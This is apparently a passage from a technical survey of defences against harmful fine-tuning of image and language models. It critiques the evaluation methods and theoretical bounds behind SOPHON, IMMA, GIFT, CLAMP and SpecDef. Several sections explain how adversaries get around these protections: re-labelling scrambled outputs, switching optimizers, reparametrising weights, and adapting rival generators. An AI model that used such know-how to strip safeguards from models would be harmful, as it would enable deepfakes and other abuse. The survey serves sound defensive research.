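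For image generators, the main weakness of existing tests is that they use old models. IMMA's evaluation and ResAlign's main experiments both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. In November 2026 Li and colleagues still relied on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ResNet-18, with artists' styles, cars, food and flowers as restricted tasks. Li, Gu and colleagues explain that one reason is that most rival methods were built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and have no version for other architectures. Using the old model makes the comparison fair but provides no direct evidence about generators released in 2025 or 2026.

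There are good reasons to doubt that the results carry over unchanged to newer generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 removes noise with a U-Net, a convolutional network of about 860 million weights that includes the separate cross-attention layers IMMA changes. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lack these separate layers because their transformers process text and image together. FLUX.1 is also much larger, with about 12 billion weights. These newer models learn to predict the difference between the noise and the picture, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise alone. A network that always predicted zero would therefore have a loss of 1 plus the average of $x_0^2$, instead of 1, so the same loss value means something different for the two kinds of model.

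Generators that work on compressed images have one part that removes noise and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. *Patronus* (2025) applies its protection against fine-tuning to both. A test of such a protection has to fine-tune each part separately and both together, because fine-tuning only one could miss a weakness in the other.

It is hard to predict whether a larger model would be easier or harder to protect. It has more capacity to keep permitted abilities while losing a restricted one, but it also has more related knowledge from which to relearn the restricted task. The advantage of pre-training almost certainly grows with model size, because nobody could train a modern generator from random weights on 20 pictures. Small models have little worth protecting, but large ones don't allow a proper scratch run, so a good test needs both.

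### A minimal set

Five combinations would cover most of these gaps at a reasonable cost:

| Model | Restricted task | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Car models, with few pictures of each | Cheap enough for hundreds of runs from every starting point |
| Vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet | The same car models | Shows whether the result depends on the architecture |
| Small diffusion model pre-trained on varied photographs without people | Faces, from a few hundred pictures | A generator that a laboratory can afford to train from scratch |
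| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | The style of an artist it already knows | Allows comparison with earlier protections |
| A current transformer-based generator | The same style, and a consenting person it has never seen | Tests the kind of model that people now adapt, on both old and new knowledge |

Classifying cars is a better restricted task than classifying digits because telling similar car models apart takes detailed features, which pre-training can supply. But the training set has to be small, because Kornblith and colleagues found that training from scratch nearly matched fine-tuning on a full dataset of car images.

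Every row also needs a second set of restricted pictures from another source and at least two neighbouring tasks. For cars, the neighbouring tasks could cover types of ordinary vehicle and models of motorcycle. For the consenting person, they could cover a close relative and an unrelated stranger.

A laboratory that can run only two rows should choose the vision transformer and the current generator. The transformer can be trained from scratch on the restricted data, even though it was expensive to pre-train, and the generator is closest to the models used to make the deepfakes that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The laboratory should drop ResNet-18 first if it fails the entry test, as it did on CIFAR-10.

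## How can protection be told apart from general damage to the model?

A model with random weights passes the comparison with training from scratch, because fine-tuning it is the same as training from scratch. A model whose weights are all zero does even better. In an ordinary network with all-zero weights, almost no weight receives a gradient, so training never gets past predicting the same class for every picture. On CIFAR-10, such a network would score 10.0% at every checkpoint with no spread between seeds, which is what SOPHON's protected classifier scored in many of its runs.

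No score based only on the restricted task can distinguish protection from general damage. For example, a generator that produces only static after fine-tuning gets an excellent similarity gap ratio. A fair test also has to show that the model resists the restricted task in particular.

### Conditions that a ruined model would fail

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists four conditions for a successful protection. Resistance means harmful fine-tuning never raises the model's harmfulness past a set level (the strong form) or needs at least a certain number of steps to do so (the weak form). Stability means the protected model does harmless tasks about as well as before. Generalization means the resistance extends to harmful data the developer didn't have, from the same domain or another. Trainability means users can still fine-tune the model on harmless data in about as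 many steps as before.

A ruined model resists all fine-tuning, so it passes the tests for resistance and generalization. Only the tests for stability and trainability can reveal the damage. For image models, these two criteria correspond to intactness and benign adaptability (how well the model can still learn permitted tasks).

A small experiment in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* shows why stability on ordinary text isn't enough to rule out general damage. It protected a Llama 2 chat model by raising the loss on harmful answers and lowering it on refusals, then fine-tuned the model on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After 75 steps, the harmfulness score was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as before any training. The protected model's loss on ordinary text had also held up. But the model could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video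 games into structured data, and its answers to harmful questions had collapsed into strings such as "a the the whole of your own". The resistance looked perfect because gibberish gets a low harmfulness score.

The paper nevertheless calls trainability optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. It warns that well-meaning users would then have a reason to undo the protection. Li and colleagues require benign adaptability, and ideally want the protected model to learn permitted tasks as well as the unprotected one does. That seems right for image generators, which people download largely to adapt.

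### What SOPHON and others measured

Protection lowered the accuracy of SOPHON's classifiers on ImageNette, their original task, by 3.4 to 4.2 points. On the 500 test pictures that Deng and colleagues used, CAFormer's errors rose from 2 to 19 and VGG's from 23 to 44. These losses are modest, but ImageNette has only ten classes, which are easy to tell apart. A network could lose much of what it has learned about pictures and still distinguish a church from a parachute.

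SOPHON does not test whether a protected model can still be fine-tuned to harmless tasks. In every fine-tuning run, the adversary trains the model on the task the protection was built to block. Deng and colleagues write that their inverse cross-entropy loss "can preserve" other tasks on the same pictures, but they report no experiment on this.

SOPHON could have tested whether its protection is specific with little extra work. It had already built CAFormers protected against five different datasets, which allows 20 tests in which a model protected against one dataset learns another. If the model protected against house numbers learned CIFAR-10 as well as the unprotected model does, that would be strong evidence that the protection is specific. For the model protected against CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 would be an even better permitted task, because it contains the same kind of small photograph with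 different classes. SOPHON's network might have learned to detect small, blurry pictures and perform badly on all of them. This would block CIFAR-10 without affecting ImageNette, so only a permitted task with similar pictures would reveal it.

Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned their protected language model on a permitted task, identifying professions, and it learned better from few examples than the ordinary model did. They point out that this comparison favors their method, because building the protection included training on that task. They left it to future work to study permitted tasks that the developer hasn't prepared for.

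*Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (Zheng, Yang and Yeh, 2024) measures learning on both restricted and permitted classes. Its method alters a pre-trained classifier so that it learns chosen classes badly from a few examples. In one test, the restricted classes were devices and the permitted ones were birds and dogs. Accuracy on devices fell from 92% to 66%, and accuracy on the others fell by no more than 3%. Dividing the first drop by the second gives a ratio of at least 8.6, a rough measure of how selective the protection is. The ratio needs to be reported with both drops, because a protection that lowers accuracy by 2 points for the adversary and 0.1 for everyone else would score 20. The method's objective also included the permitted classes, so, as with the professions, the result covers only tasks the developer had in mind.

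### Control runs

A developer who wants to rule out general damage can add four kinds of run:

| Run | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Change every layer at random by as much as the protection did, then fine-tune to the restricted task | Any change this large makes a model hard to adapt |
| Damage the model at random until its original-task score matches the protected model's, then fine-tune to the restricted task | The model resists because it has become worse in general |
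| Use the same method to block a different task, then fine-tune to the restricted task | The method obstructs all learning, whatever its target |
| Fine-tune the protected model to several unrelated permitted tasks | The protected model can't learn anything new |

For the random change, let $\theta_l$ be the unprotected weights of layer $l$ and $\theta'_l$ the protected ones. The control model has the weights

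$$\theta^{\text{random}}_l = \theta_l + \lVert\theta'_l-\theta_l\rVert\,u_l$$

where $u_l$ is a random direction of length 1. This control is easy to beat, because a random change usually does much less harm than a deliberate one of the same size. Matching the original-task score is more demanding. For SOPHON, the experimenter would add noise to the unprotected CAFormer until its accuracy on ImageNette fell to the protected model's 96.2%. If the noisy model then reached 80% on CIFAR-10 and the protected one stayed near 15%, a loss of 3.4 points on the original task couldn't explain the difference. Networks with the same score can be damaged in different ways, so it would be worth repeating this with another kind of damage, such as setting random weights to zero.

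All these runs need the same fine-tuning budget. Each permitted task also needs its own unprotected and scratch runs, so that the experimenter can calculate how much of the pre-training advantage the protection removes from that task. Suppose the protection removes 93% of the advantage on the restricted task. On a permitted task, the unprotected model reaches 88%, the scratch run 58% and the protected model 85%. The protection has removed only 3 points of a 30-point advantage there, or 10%, so it is specific to the restricted task. If the protected model had reached only 61% on the permitted task, the protection would have removed 90% of the advantage there too, and the model would be little better than random weights as a starting point for either task.

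An adversary may try 50 fine-tuning settings, but someone adapting a generator to draw their dog will probably use the defaults. A protected model that learns permitted tasks only after a careful search has still become worse for most users. So it makes sense to report how well the model learns these tasks with default settings, in addition to the results of the matched search.

### When accuracy falls below chance

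With the two lowest learning rates, SOPHON's protected classifier ended at about 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which it could do only by keeping some information about the right answers. How much it kept depends on the pattern of its errors. In a two-class task, 1% accuracy is as good as 99%. With ten classes, ruling out the network's answer leaves nine, and guessing among those gives only 11%. But if the network calls nearly every cat a ship and nearly every ship a frog, renaming its answers recovers almost everything. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pictures of class $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, out of $N$ pictures. The best accuracy that renaming can achieve is

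$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i\, n_{ij}$$

For a network with 1% accuracy, this could be from 11% to about 99%. The SOPHON paper doesn't give the counts needed to calculate it.

Even these counts use only the network's top answer, and after training with inverse cross-entropy, the network may often rank the correct class last. Henderson and colleagues added a calibration step to their simulated adversary that would detect this. The step multiplies the network's raw scores by a matrix $W$, with entries between −1 and 1, chosen to fit the correct labels as well as possible. For example, $W=-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, reverses the ranking. They report that adding the step modestly improved their protection. In an evaluation, the experimenter could fit $W$ on a few labeled pictures and report accuracy with and without it. A large rise in accuracy would mean that the protection had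 scrambled the network's answers but left much of its knowledge intact.

Accuracy is also a confusing measure of progress in these runs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the protected model's accuracy rose from 1.0% after one epoch to 9.8% after 15. That rise may reflect a loss of information, because the network may have gone from avoiding the right class to giving every picture the same answer. In SOPHON's main comparison, with nominally the same settings, the protected model was at 10.0% after one epoch. The two tests may have used networks protected with different losses, since the uniform loss pushes accuracy toward chance and inverse cross-entropy pushes it toward zero.

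### GIFT and the retention of safe concepts

GIFT is an attempt to protect an image generator with less damage than IMMA does. Abdalla and colleagues alternate two kinds of training step. One trains the whole noise-removing network on safe pictures with the ordinary denoising loss. The other changes only the cross-attention layers, using pictures $x_m$ of the restricted concept $c_m$ and the loss

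$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_m,t,c_m)-\epsilon\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_j \text{MSE}\big(z^{(j)},\,\epsilon^{(j)}\big)$$

The first term makes the network bad at removing noise from these pictures. The second, weighted by $\beta$, turns the network's internal response to the concept into noise. Here $z^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$, and $\epsilon^{(j)}$ is random noise with the same mean and variance. The second term targets the inner layers because a network's final output can't contain more information about its input than those layers do, so removing information from them also removes it from the output. If only the output is ruined, the inner layers can still hold information that fine-tuning can recover, as may have happened in SOPHON's 1% runs.

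GIFT never simulates the adversary's fine-tuning. Its inner loop is the safe training, and Abdalla and colleagues argue that the order of the steps helps to preserve safe concepts. If $\psi$ is the cross-attention weights, $L_P$ the safe loss, $L_I$ the restricted one, and $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_I$ their learning rates, one step of each gives approximately

$$\psi - \alpha_P\nabla L_P - \alpha_I\nabla L_I + \alpha_P\alpha_I\,\nabla^2 L_I\,\nabla L_P$$

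Adding the two losses together would not produce the last term. They credit this term with keeping the block from interfering with the safe training, but any method that alternates such steps has a similar term, and the two learning rates make it small.

GIFT was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artists' styles and sexually explicit pictures. The developer and the adversary always had different pictures of the same concept. For the styles, each had 20 generated imitations per artist, and for the explicit pictures, a sample of 40 was divided between them. The adversary used DreamBooth for the objects, and a further test with LoRA also failed to restore what GIFT had blocked.

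To measure retention, they fine-tuned each protected model on an unrelated safe object and scored the pictures with CLIP and LPIPS, which tests benign adaptability. For example, they taught a particular bass guitar to a generator protected against a plush tortoise. Averaged over the 26 objects, models protected with GIFT learned safe objects nearly as well as the unprotected generator, while models protected with IMMA did much worse. On the restricted objects, GIFT's CLIP scores were similar to IMMA's, though its pictures tended to resemble the references somewhat more. IMMA's extra resistance therefore came with a general loss of the ability to learn. IMMA also blocked explicit pictures but made the model worse at learning everything else.

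However, a guitar looks nothing like a plush tortoise. Abdalla and colleagues expect more damage where safe and unsafe concepts share visual features, so another plush toy would have been a harder test. They also found that training for 1,000 more steps on a harmless prompt, such as a barn and mountains, improved the learning of safe concepts and even strengthened the block on explicit ones. They don't explain why, but the result suggests that some of the remaining damage wasn't needed for the protection, since they could repair it without weakening the block.

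### A model meant to resist all fine-tuning

Some developers want a model to resist fine-tuning on every task. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, private mask pre-training, for publishing language models that only authorized users can fine-tune. It picks 70% of the weights early on, trains only those, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the list of trained ones, the mask, secret. Authorized users get the mask and update only the weights it lists. Anyone else also changes the untrained weights, which should make fine-tuning less stable. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which task to block, but the public also loses fine-tuning for permitted tasks. The relevant comparison is therefore between users with the mask and users without it.

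On a model with about 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning without the mask reached an average of 59.6% over nine scores from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 68.6% for an ordinary model with the same training budget. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the released model's abilities, because the two models scored about the same before fine-tuning. But both were then close to guessing, with 50.8% and 50.7% on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, so their similar scores are no evidence that the protected model's abilities are intact. Training only 70% of the weights may have produced a weaker model, and comparing how well the two models predict ordinary text would help to settle this. Authorized fine-tuning matched or beat unauthorized fine-tuning but recovered only part of the loss, so general damage remains a possible explanation for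 the rest.

The results on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, need the same care as SOPHON's 1% runs. Low-compute fine-tuning with LoRA gave 54.5% accuracy for the ordinary model and 44.0% for the masked one. RTE has two classes, so swapping the masked model's answers would give 56.0%, and the 10.5-point drop is not evidence of lost ability.

Wang and colleagues included a good control, another model trained with a random mask of the same size. It was easier to fine-tune than the protected model on most tasks. Leaving 30% of the weights untrained therefore can't account for all of the resistance. The resistance also depends on which weights the developer leaves untrained.

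## Can a mathematical bound take the place of testing?

A proof could establish a lower limit on the amount of training needed to adapt a protected model, which testing can't do. In *Representation Noising*, the developer's goal is to make that limit, counted in training steps, as high as possible. If a developer could prove that the limit was 100,000 steps, nobody would have to try 50 learning rates to check it.

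Researchers have published several bounds on fine-tuning since 2025. Most of them depend on the shape of the loss around the released weights.

### Curvature and the condition number

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. The loss often resembles a long valley, with steep walls and a nearly level floor. The learning rate has to be small enough that a step doesn't overshoot the walls, so progress along the floor is slow. The condition number $\kappa$ measures how stretched the valley is:

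$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvature, and a perfectly round bowl has $\kappa = 1$.

Suppose the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the adversary uses plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$. If $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the best weights, a classical result guarantees that

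$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

For $\kappa = 10$, the squared distance shrinks by at least 10% per step, so a hundredfold reduction takes at most 44 steps, since $0.9^{44}\approx 0.01$. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, it shrinks by at least 0.1% per step, and the same reduction can take up to about 4,600 steps. In general, the bound is about $4.6\,\kappa$ steps.

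### Protection through the condition number

Zheng and colleagues built a protection on this bound. Their adversary trains a linear probe on top of a fixed feature extractor. In their theory, the extractor is linear too, and multiplies each input by a matrix $\theta$. If the probe minimizes squared error on a table of inputs $X$, the matrix of curvatures is, up to a constant factor,

$$H(\theta)=\theta^\top X^\top X\,\theta$$

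The developer can choose $\theta$ to stretch the valley for the restricted inputs and make it rounder for the original ones. The training objective combines a term that raises the restricted task's condition number, a term that lowers the original task's, and the ordinary loss on the original task. Zheng and colleagues proved that a small enough step on either condition-number term alone moves that number in the intended direction. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold when training uses all three terms together.

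This approach can't work when both tasks use the same inputs, because the formula for $H$ contains the inputs but not the labels. For example, guessing people's sexual orientation from a set of photographs would have the same condition number as checking whether they wear glasses, and no choice of $\theta$ could raise one without raising the other. More generally, Zheng and colleagues found that success depends on the angles between the main directions in which the two sets of inputs vary. If these directions line up perfectly, in the same order, no $\theta$ can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible. EncoderLock and non-transferable pruning had similar trouble with digit datasets that look alike.

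The experiments with linear models matched the theory. On the house data, probes trained on the protected features approached their best weights more slowly than probes on the raw inputs when predicting sale price, and faster when predicting lot size. IMMA slowed convergence on both tasks. Zheng and colleagues also turned MNIST into ten yes-or-no tasks, one per digit, and protected against each task, using each of the other nine as the original task. Their method succeeded by their criterion for all 90 pairs, while optimizing the condition numbers directly failed for 32.

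The restricted digit's condition number rose 6.3-fold on average, so the classical bound allows about 6.3 times as many steps. That increase is a small obstacle for a linear probe that trains in seconds. An adversary could also avoid gradient descent, because the best linear probe for squared error has an exact solution. A computer finds this solution almost instantly when each house is described by 79 numbers.

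Zheng and colleagues protected two deep networks, to which the theory no longer applies. Both were ImageNet classifiers, and the restricted task was recognizing either car models or the country where a photograph was taken. With countries as the restricted task, protection made the condition number 3.3 times as large for ResNet-18 and 20.9 times as large for a vision transformer. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 65.0% with countries and to 62.4% with car models. The transformer's accuracy rose by about one point in both cases.

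These condition numbers are rough estimates because Zheng and colleagues computed them from groups of 100 pictures to save memory. ResNet-18 represents each picture with 512 features, and 100 pictures can cover at most 100 of the 512 directions. The estimates therefore leave out most of the directions in which a probe trained on the full dataset might learn slowly.

### Why a slow bound doesn't prove slow learning

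The classical bound is an upper limit on the remaining error, so it guarantees that the adversary will finish by a certain time, but the developer needs a guarantee that the adversary won't finish sooner. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection to the condition-number approach.

An adversary who wants a working classifier doesn't need the weights to reach their best values, and the loss can fall much faster than the weights approach them. Suppose a loss has only two weights, with a curvature of 1,000 for one and 1 for the other, so that $\kappa = 1{,}000$. If each weight starts at a distance of 1 from its best value, the loss starts 500.5 above its minimum. One step with a learning rate of 1/1,000 corrects the first weight completely and the second by a thousandth, which leaves the loss only 0.499 above the minimum. That step removes 99.9% of the excess loss but only halves the squared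 distance to the best weights.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound to go with the upper one. Let $\Delta_t$ be the excess loss after $t$ steps, $g_t$ the gradient at that point and $\eta$ the learning rate. If $\kappa > 2$ and $\eta$ is at least $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ but less than $2/\sigma_{\max}$, then

$$\Delta_{t+1}\ge\left(1-\tfrac1\kappa\right)^{3(t+1)}\Delta_0-\left(\eta-\tfrac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(1-\tfrac1\kappa\right)^{3(t-i)}\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

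(The paper starts the sum at $i=1$, but the two-weight example violates the inequality unless the sum includes the first gradient.) A large condition number keeps the first term high, and small gradients keep the subtracted term low, so the developer needs both. Nguyen and colleagues call the second property a plateau, where the restricted loss is high around the released weights but almost level, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. Even where the gradient is small, the model can be far from learning the restricted task, because the excess loss can be as large as $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ may be tiny.

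In the two-weight example, the lower bound is negative after one step, so it correctly gives no guarantee that any excess loss remains. If only the second weight starts out wrong, the gradient is small, and the bound guarantees some excess loss for about 400 steps. The bound is cautious, because 45% of the excess loss remains at that point.

The theorem requires the curvature to stay between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ everywhere, with $\sigma_{\min}$ above zero, so the loss can have only one minimum. It also requires every step to use the whole dataset, but nearly everyone trains on small batches. Nguyen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

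The bound also contains the gradient at every step of the adversary's run, which a developer can't know in advance. Under the theorem's assumptions, gradients never grow, so the developer could use the size of the first one as an upper limit for the rest. But in a real network, gradients can grow when fine-tuning reaches the edge of a plateau. This may have happened when SOPHON's protected classifier was fine-tuned with Adam and its accuracy stayed at 10% for 2,500 steps, then climbed to 50%.

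Nguyen and colleagues based a method called BECON on this analysis. It promotes both plateaus and a large condition number, and they tested it only on language models. After 5 epochs of purely harmful fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 1.0 for BECON and 42.6 for TAR. After 100 epochs, it was 52.5 for BECON and 54.9 for TAR. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, as expected from their theorem.

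The evidence that plateaus matter is mixed. When the fine-tuning data combined mathematics problems with harmful examples, the condition-number terms alone lowered the harmfulness score from 23.9 to 20.1, the plateau term alone lowered it to 10.4, and both together lowered it to 3.7. On two other datasets, the condition-number terms alone did about as well as the full method. The condition-number terms estimate curvature from gradient sizes on parts of a batch, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the condition number from that of plateaus.

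### CLAMP and the rest of the fine-tuning path

SOPHON and IMMA have no comparable theory. They simulate a short attack and rely on the result carrying over to longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a bound on the error that this causes. Suppose the developer simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps but the adversary takes $T_{\text{test}}$. For a small learning rate, the relative error in the gradient that the developer follows is at most about

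$$\eta\,\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the adversary's and the developer's losses, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. The first term comes from ignoring second derivatives, as SOPHON does, and remains even when the two attacks are equally long. With $M_-=M_+=10$, $G=1$ and $\eta=0.0001$, a simulation of 50 steps has an error of up to 5% for a real attack of 50 steps and up to 15% for one of 100. For an attack of 5,000 steps, the formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it no longer guarantees that the developer is moving the weights in a useful direction.

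CLAMP, short for Contractive Long-horizon Attacker Mitigation via Progress-bounding, tries to limit everything that happens after the simulated steps. Sarker and colleagues do this by making harmful fine-tuning contractive, so that each update is smaller than the one before. Let $T(\omega)$ be the weights that one update produces from weights $\omega$. The update is contractive in some region if there is a number $c<1$ such that

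$$\lVert T(\omega)-T(\omega')\rVert\le c\,\lVert\omega-\omega'\rVert$$

for any two sets of weights in the region. Each step is then at most $c$ times as long as the last. If the first step after the simulation has length $s$, the adversary can move the weights by at most

$$B=s+cs+c^2s+\dots=\frac{s}{1-c}$$

from that point on, however long they train. If $g$ is the gradient when the simulation ends and $M$ limits the curvature nearby, the restricted loss can fall by at most $\lVert g\rVert B+\tfrac{M}{2}B^2$ more. CLAMP adds this to the fall during the simulated steps and trains the released weights to keep the total small.

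The result is very sensitive to $c$. The next table uses invented values of $s=0.01$, $\lVert g\rVert=0.5$ and $M=1$:

| $c$ | Farthest the weights can still move | Most the loss can still fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 55 |

To estimate $c$, CLAMP moves the weights slightly in a few directions and measures the ratio of the resulting change in the next update to the size of the move. The true $c$ is the largest such ratio over all directions, so a few probes will usually underestimate it. If the estimate is 0.99 and the true value is 0.999, the real limit in this example is 55 times as high as the calculated one. The calculated limit can help train a protection, but it doesn't certify the finished model.

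The objective has two other terms. One raises the curvature along the simulated adversary's path. The other keeps the restricted loss high at the start, because a model that had already learned the restricted task would also gain little from fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues want the adversary to approach good weights very slowly, while CLAMP is meant to make fine-tuning settle quickly on bad ones. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss with a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$, the contraction factor is $1-1/\kappa$, so a small condition number $\kappa$ means fast convergence.

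Sarker and colleagues compared the two approaches over short and long fine-tuning runs. They scored generators with the similarity gap ratio and classifiers with the same formula applied to accuracy. In both cases, a higher percentage means stronger protection.

| Restricted task | Protection | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying car models (10 and 50 epochs) | Condition number | 7.9% | 1.6% |
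| Classifying car models (10 and 50 epochs) | CLAMP | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Generating blocked concepts (5 and 35 epochs) | Condition number | −2.0% | −5.8% |
| Generating blocked concepts (5 and 35 epochs) | CLAMP | 25.2% | 28.6% |

The standard training set of car pictures has 8,144 images, so 50 epochs would be about 3,200 steps with batches of 128. Over that many steps, CLAMP kept most of its protection, while the condition-number protection nearly disappeared, as *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* would suggest. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLAMP's average was 26.7%, compared with 4.6% for IMMA. CLAMP's pictures looked like noise, while IMMA's sometimes still had recognizable shapes. CLAMP also harmed permitted fine-tuning of the generator less, with a loss of 7.7% compared with 13.9% for IMMA.

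A shortfall of 24.5% still leaves the adversary with about three quarters of the unprotected model's accuracy. If the unprotected model reached 80% on the car pictures, the protected one would reach about 60%. The task has 196 classes, so guessing would give only 0.5%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the protected model a lot about cars, and the model may not have settled even then.

It is unclear whether that is better than training from scratch, because CLAMP was compared only with unprotected models and rival protections. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, training from scratch nearly matched fine-tuning on the full set of car pictures, so a protected model that ends a quarter below the unprotected one could be a worse starting point than random weights. Training CLAMP's own network from scratch with the same settings would show whether it is.

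The contraction factor also depends on the learning rate $\eta$. For gradient descent in a direction with curvature $h$, the factor is $|1-\eta h|$, which is below 1 only when $\eta$ is between 0 and $2/h$. A bound derived for one learning rate may therefore not hold for another. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that CLAMP weakens when real fine-tuning differs from the simulated fine-tuning.

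### The limits of controlling speed

Rosati and colleagues describe many of these protections as ways of controlling the convergence rate, and they built one, SpecDef, that does only this. SpecDef rewrites some of a network's layers so that its outputs stay the same but its loss has much higher curvature. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds two divided by the largest curvature, so the adversary has to use a tiny learning rate. If the curvature is high enough, the updates become too small to change the weights at the computer's limited precision.

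SpecDef did well in the paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fine-tuning with LoRA restored Van Gogh's style within 10 epochs in a model protected with IMMA, but failed to do so within 50 epochs in one protected with SpecDef. Another test involved fine-tuning a model from which nudity had been erased. A detector counted about 311 instances of nudity with no further protection, 128 with IMMA and none with SpecDef. However, SpecDef is designed to slow fine-tuning for every task, including harmless ones.

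SpecDef's theory starts from standard formulas for how many steps gradient descent takes. Like the classical bound, these formulas give a number of steps that is enough to reach the goal. Raising that number doesn't prove that the adversary needs more steps, so Nguyen and colleagues' objection applies here too.

The same paper proves a limit on all protections of this type. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and the curvature depends on which set the developer publishes. An adversary with enough knowledge can switch to an equivalent but larger network that trains quickly again. The added size grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the developer inflated the weights. Inflating them a millionfold instead of a thousandfold makes the obstacle a thousand times as large, but only about doubles the size the adversary must add to get around it. Experiments with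 a language model showed the predicted pattern.

This result also depends on assumptions, including inputs of limited size and activation functions that don't amplify differences much. Under these conditions, Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can slow training without limit only by acting on the weight matrices, which the adversary can reverse. But the theorem is about training speed. If a protection had really erased a generator's information about an artist, restoring fast training wouldn't bring that information back. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future protections will have to do something other than slow convergence.

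### What the guarantees cover

None of these results gives a lower limit on the adversary's cost under realistic conditions:

| Result | What it limits | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound, used by Zheng and colleagues | The longest that training can take | Convex loss, gradient descent with a fixed step size |
| Nguyen and colleagues' lower bound | The least excess loss that remains | Convex loss, full-batch gradient descent, known gradients |
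| Sarker and colleagues' bound | The most the loss can still fall | A local region, with the simulated optimizer and learning rate |
| Rosati and colleagues' theorem | The adversary's cost of restoring fast training | Protections that work by slowing convergence |

The convexity assumption is realistic if the adversary trains only a linear probe. It fails if they update the whole network, because the loss then has many local minima, and the curvature at the released weights gives little information about the others.

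The assumption of a single optimizer is just as restrictive. Nesterov's method, a standard refinement of gradient descent, roughly replaces $\kappa$ in the classical bound with its square root. For $\kappa=1{,}000$, this cuts the 4,600 steps to about 150. Adam rescales each weight's updates separately, so the classical bound doesn't apply to it.

None of the bounds includes the resources needed to train from scratch, either. Zheng and colleagues come closest, with a comparison to a linear probe on the raw input.

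To prove that adapting a protected model takes as much training as starting from scratch, a developer would have to show that the released weights save no training under any method an adversary could use. No published bound comes close to doing this.

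## Is training from scratch the choice an adversary would really face?

Deng and colleagues treat training from scratch as the worst case because their adversary has only one pre-trained model to work with. In practice, someone who finds a protected generator hard to adapt can download a different generator, an older version of the same one, or a copy that another user has already adapted. The cost of reaching a target level $p$ is then the lowest of three costs:

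$$C(p)=\min\big(C_{\text{protected}}(p),\;C_{\text{scratch}}(p),\;C_{\text{other}}(p)\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of reaching the target performance on the restricted task when starting from the best alternative model. This cost is close to zero if a ready-made model already performs that well.

Suppose, as an invented example, that adapting a generator takes 1 GPU hour and a protection raises this to 500. Training from scratch takes 160 GPU hours, and adapting a rival model takes 2. The protected model easily passes the comparison with training from scratch, but the adversary can adapt the rival model instead, so the protection adds only one GPU hour to the adversary's work.

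Now suppose the adversary needs pictures more convincing than any rival model can produce, and training a generator that good takes 200,000 hours. If adapting the protected model still takes 500 hours, the model falls far short in the comparison with training from scratch, even though its protection added 499 hours to the adversary's work.

### Other models to start from

Henderson and colleagues point out that when developers restrict access to a model, an adversary can turn to an equally capable open one. The same problem applies to their own proposal, task blocking. Protection still matters if the protected model is much better than the alternatives, or if most developers of strong models protect theirs too.

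The second condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because a few models account for most adaptation. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted search results for ten families of open video generators on a large model-sharing site and an archive of it. One family accounted for 62% of the variants made for sexual content, and the top three for 86%. Protections from three developers would therefore have covered the models used for most of these variants. But users might then have moved to the other seven families, and no developer can recall weights people have already downloaded.

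Stable Diffusion's history suggests that users do move. Its developer filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2, which came out only months after version 1. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on the same sharing site. They give the number tagged as sexual and its ratio to the rest, from which the last column follows:

| Version | First release | Variants tagged as sexual | Other variants |
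|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | about 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | about 27,600 |

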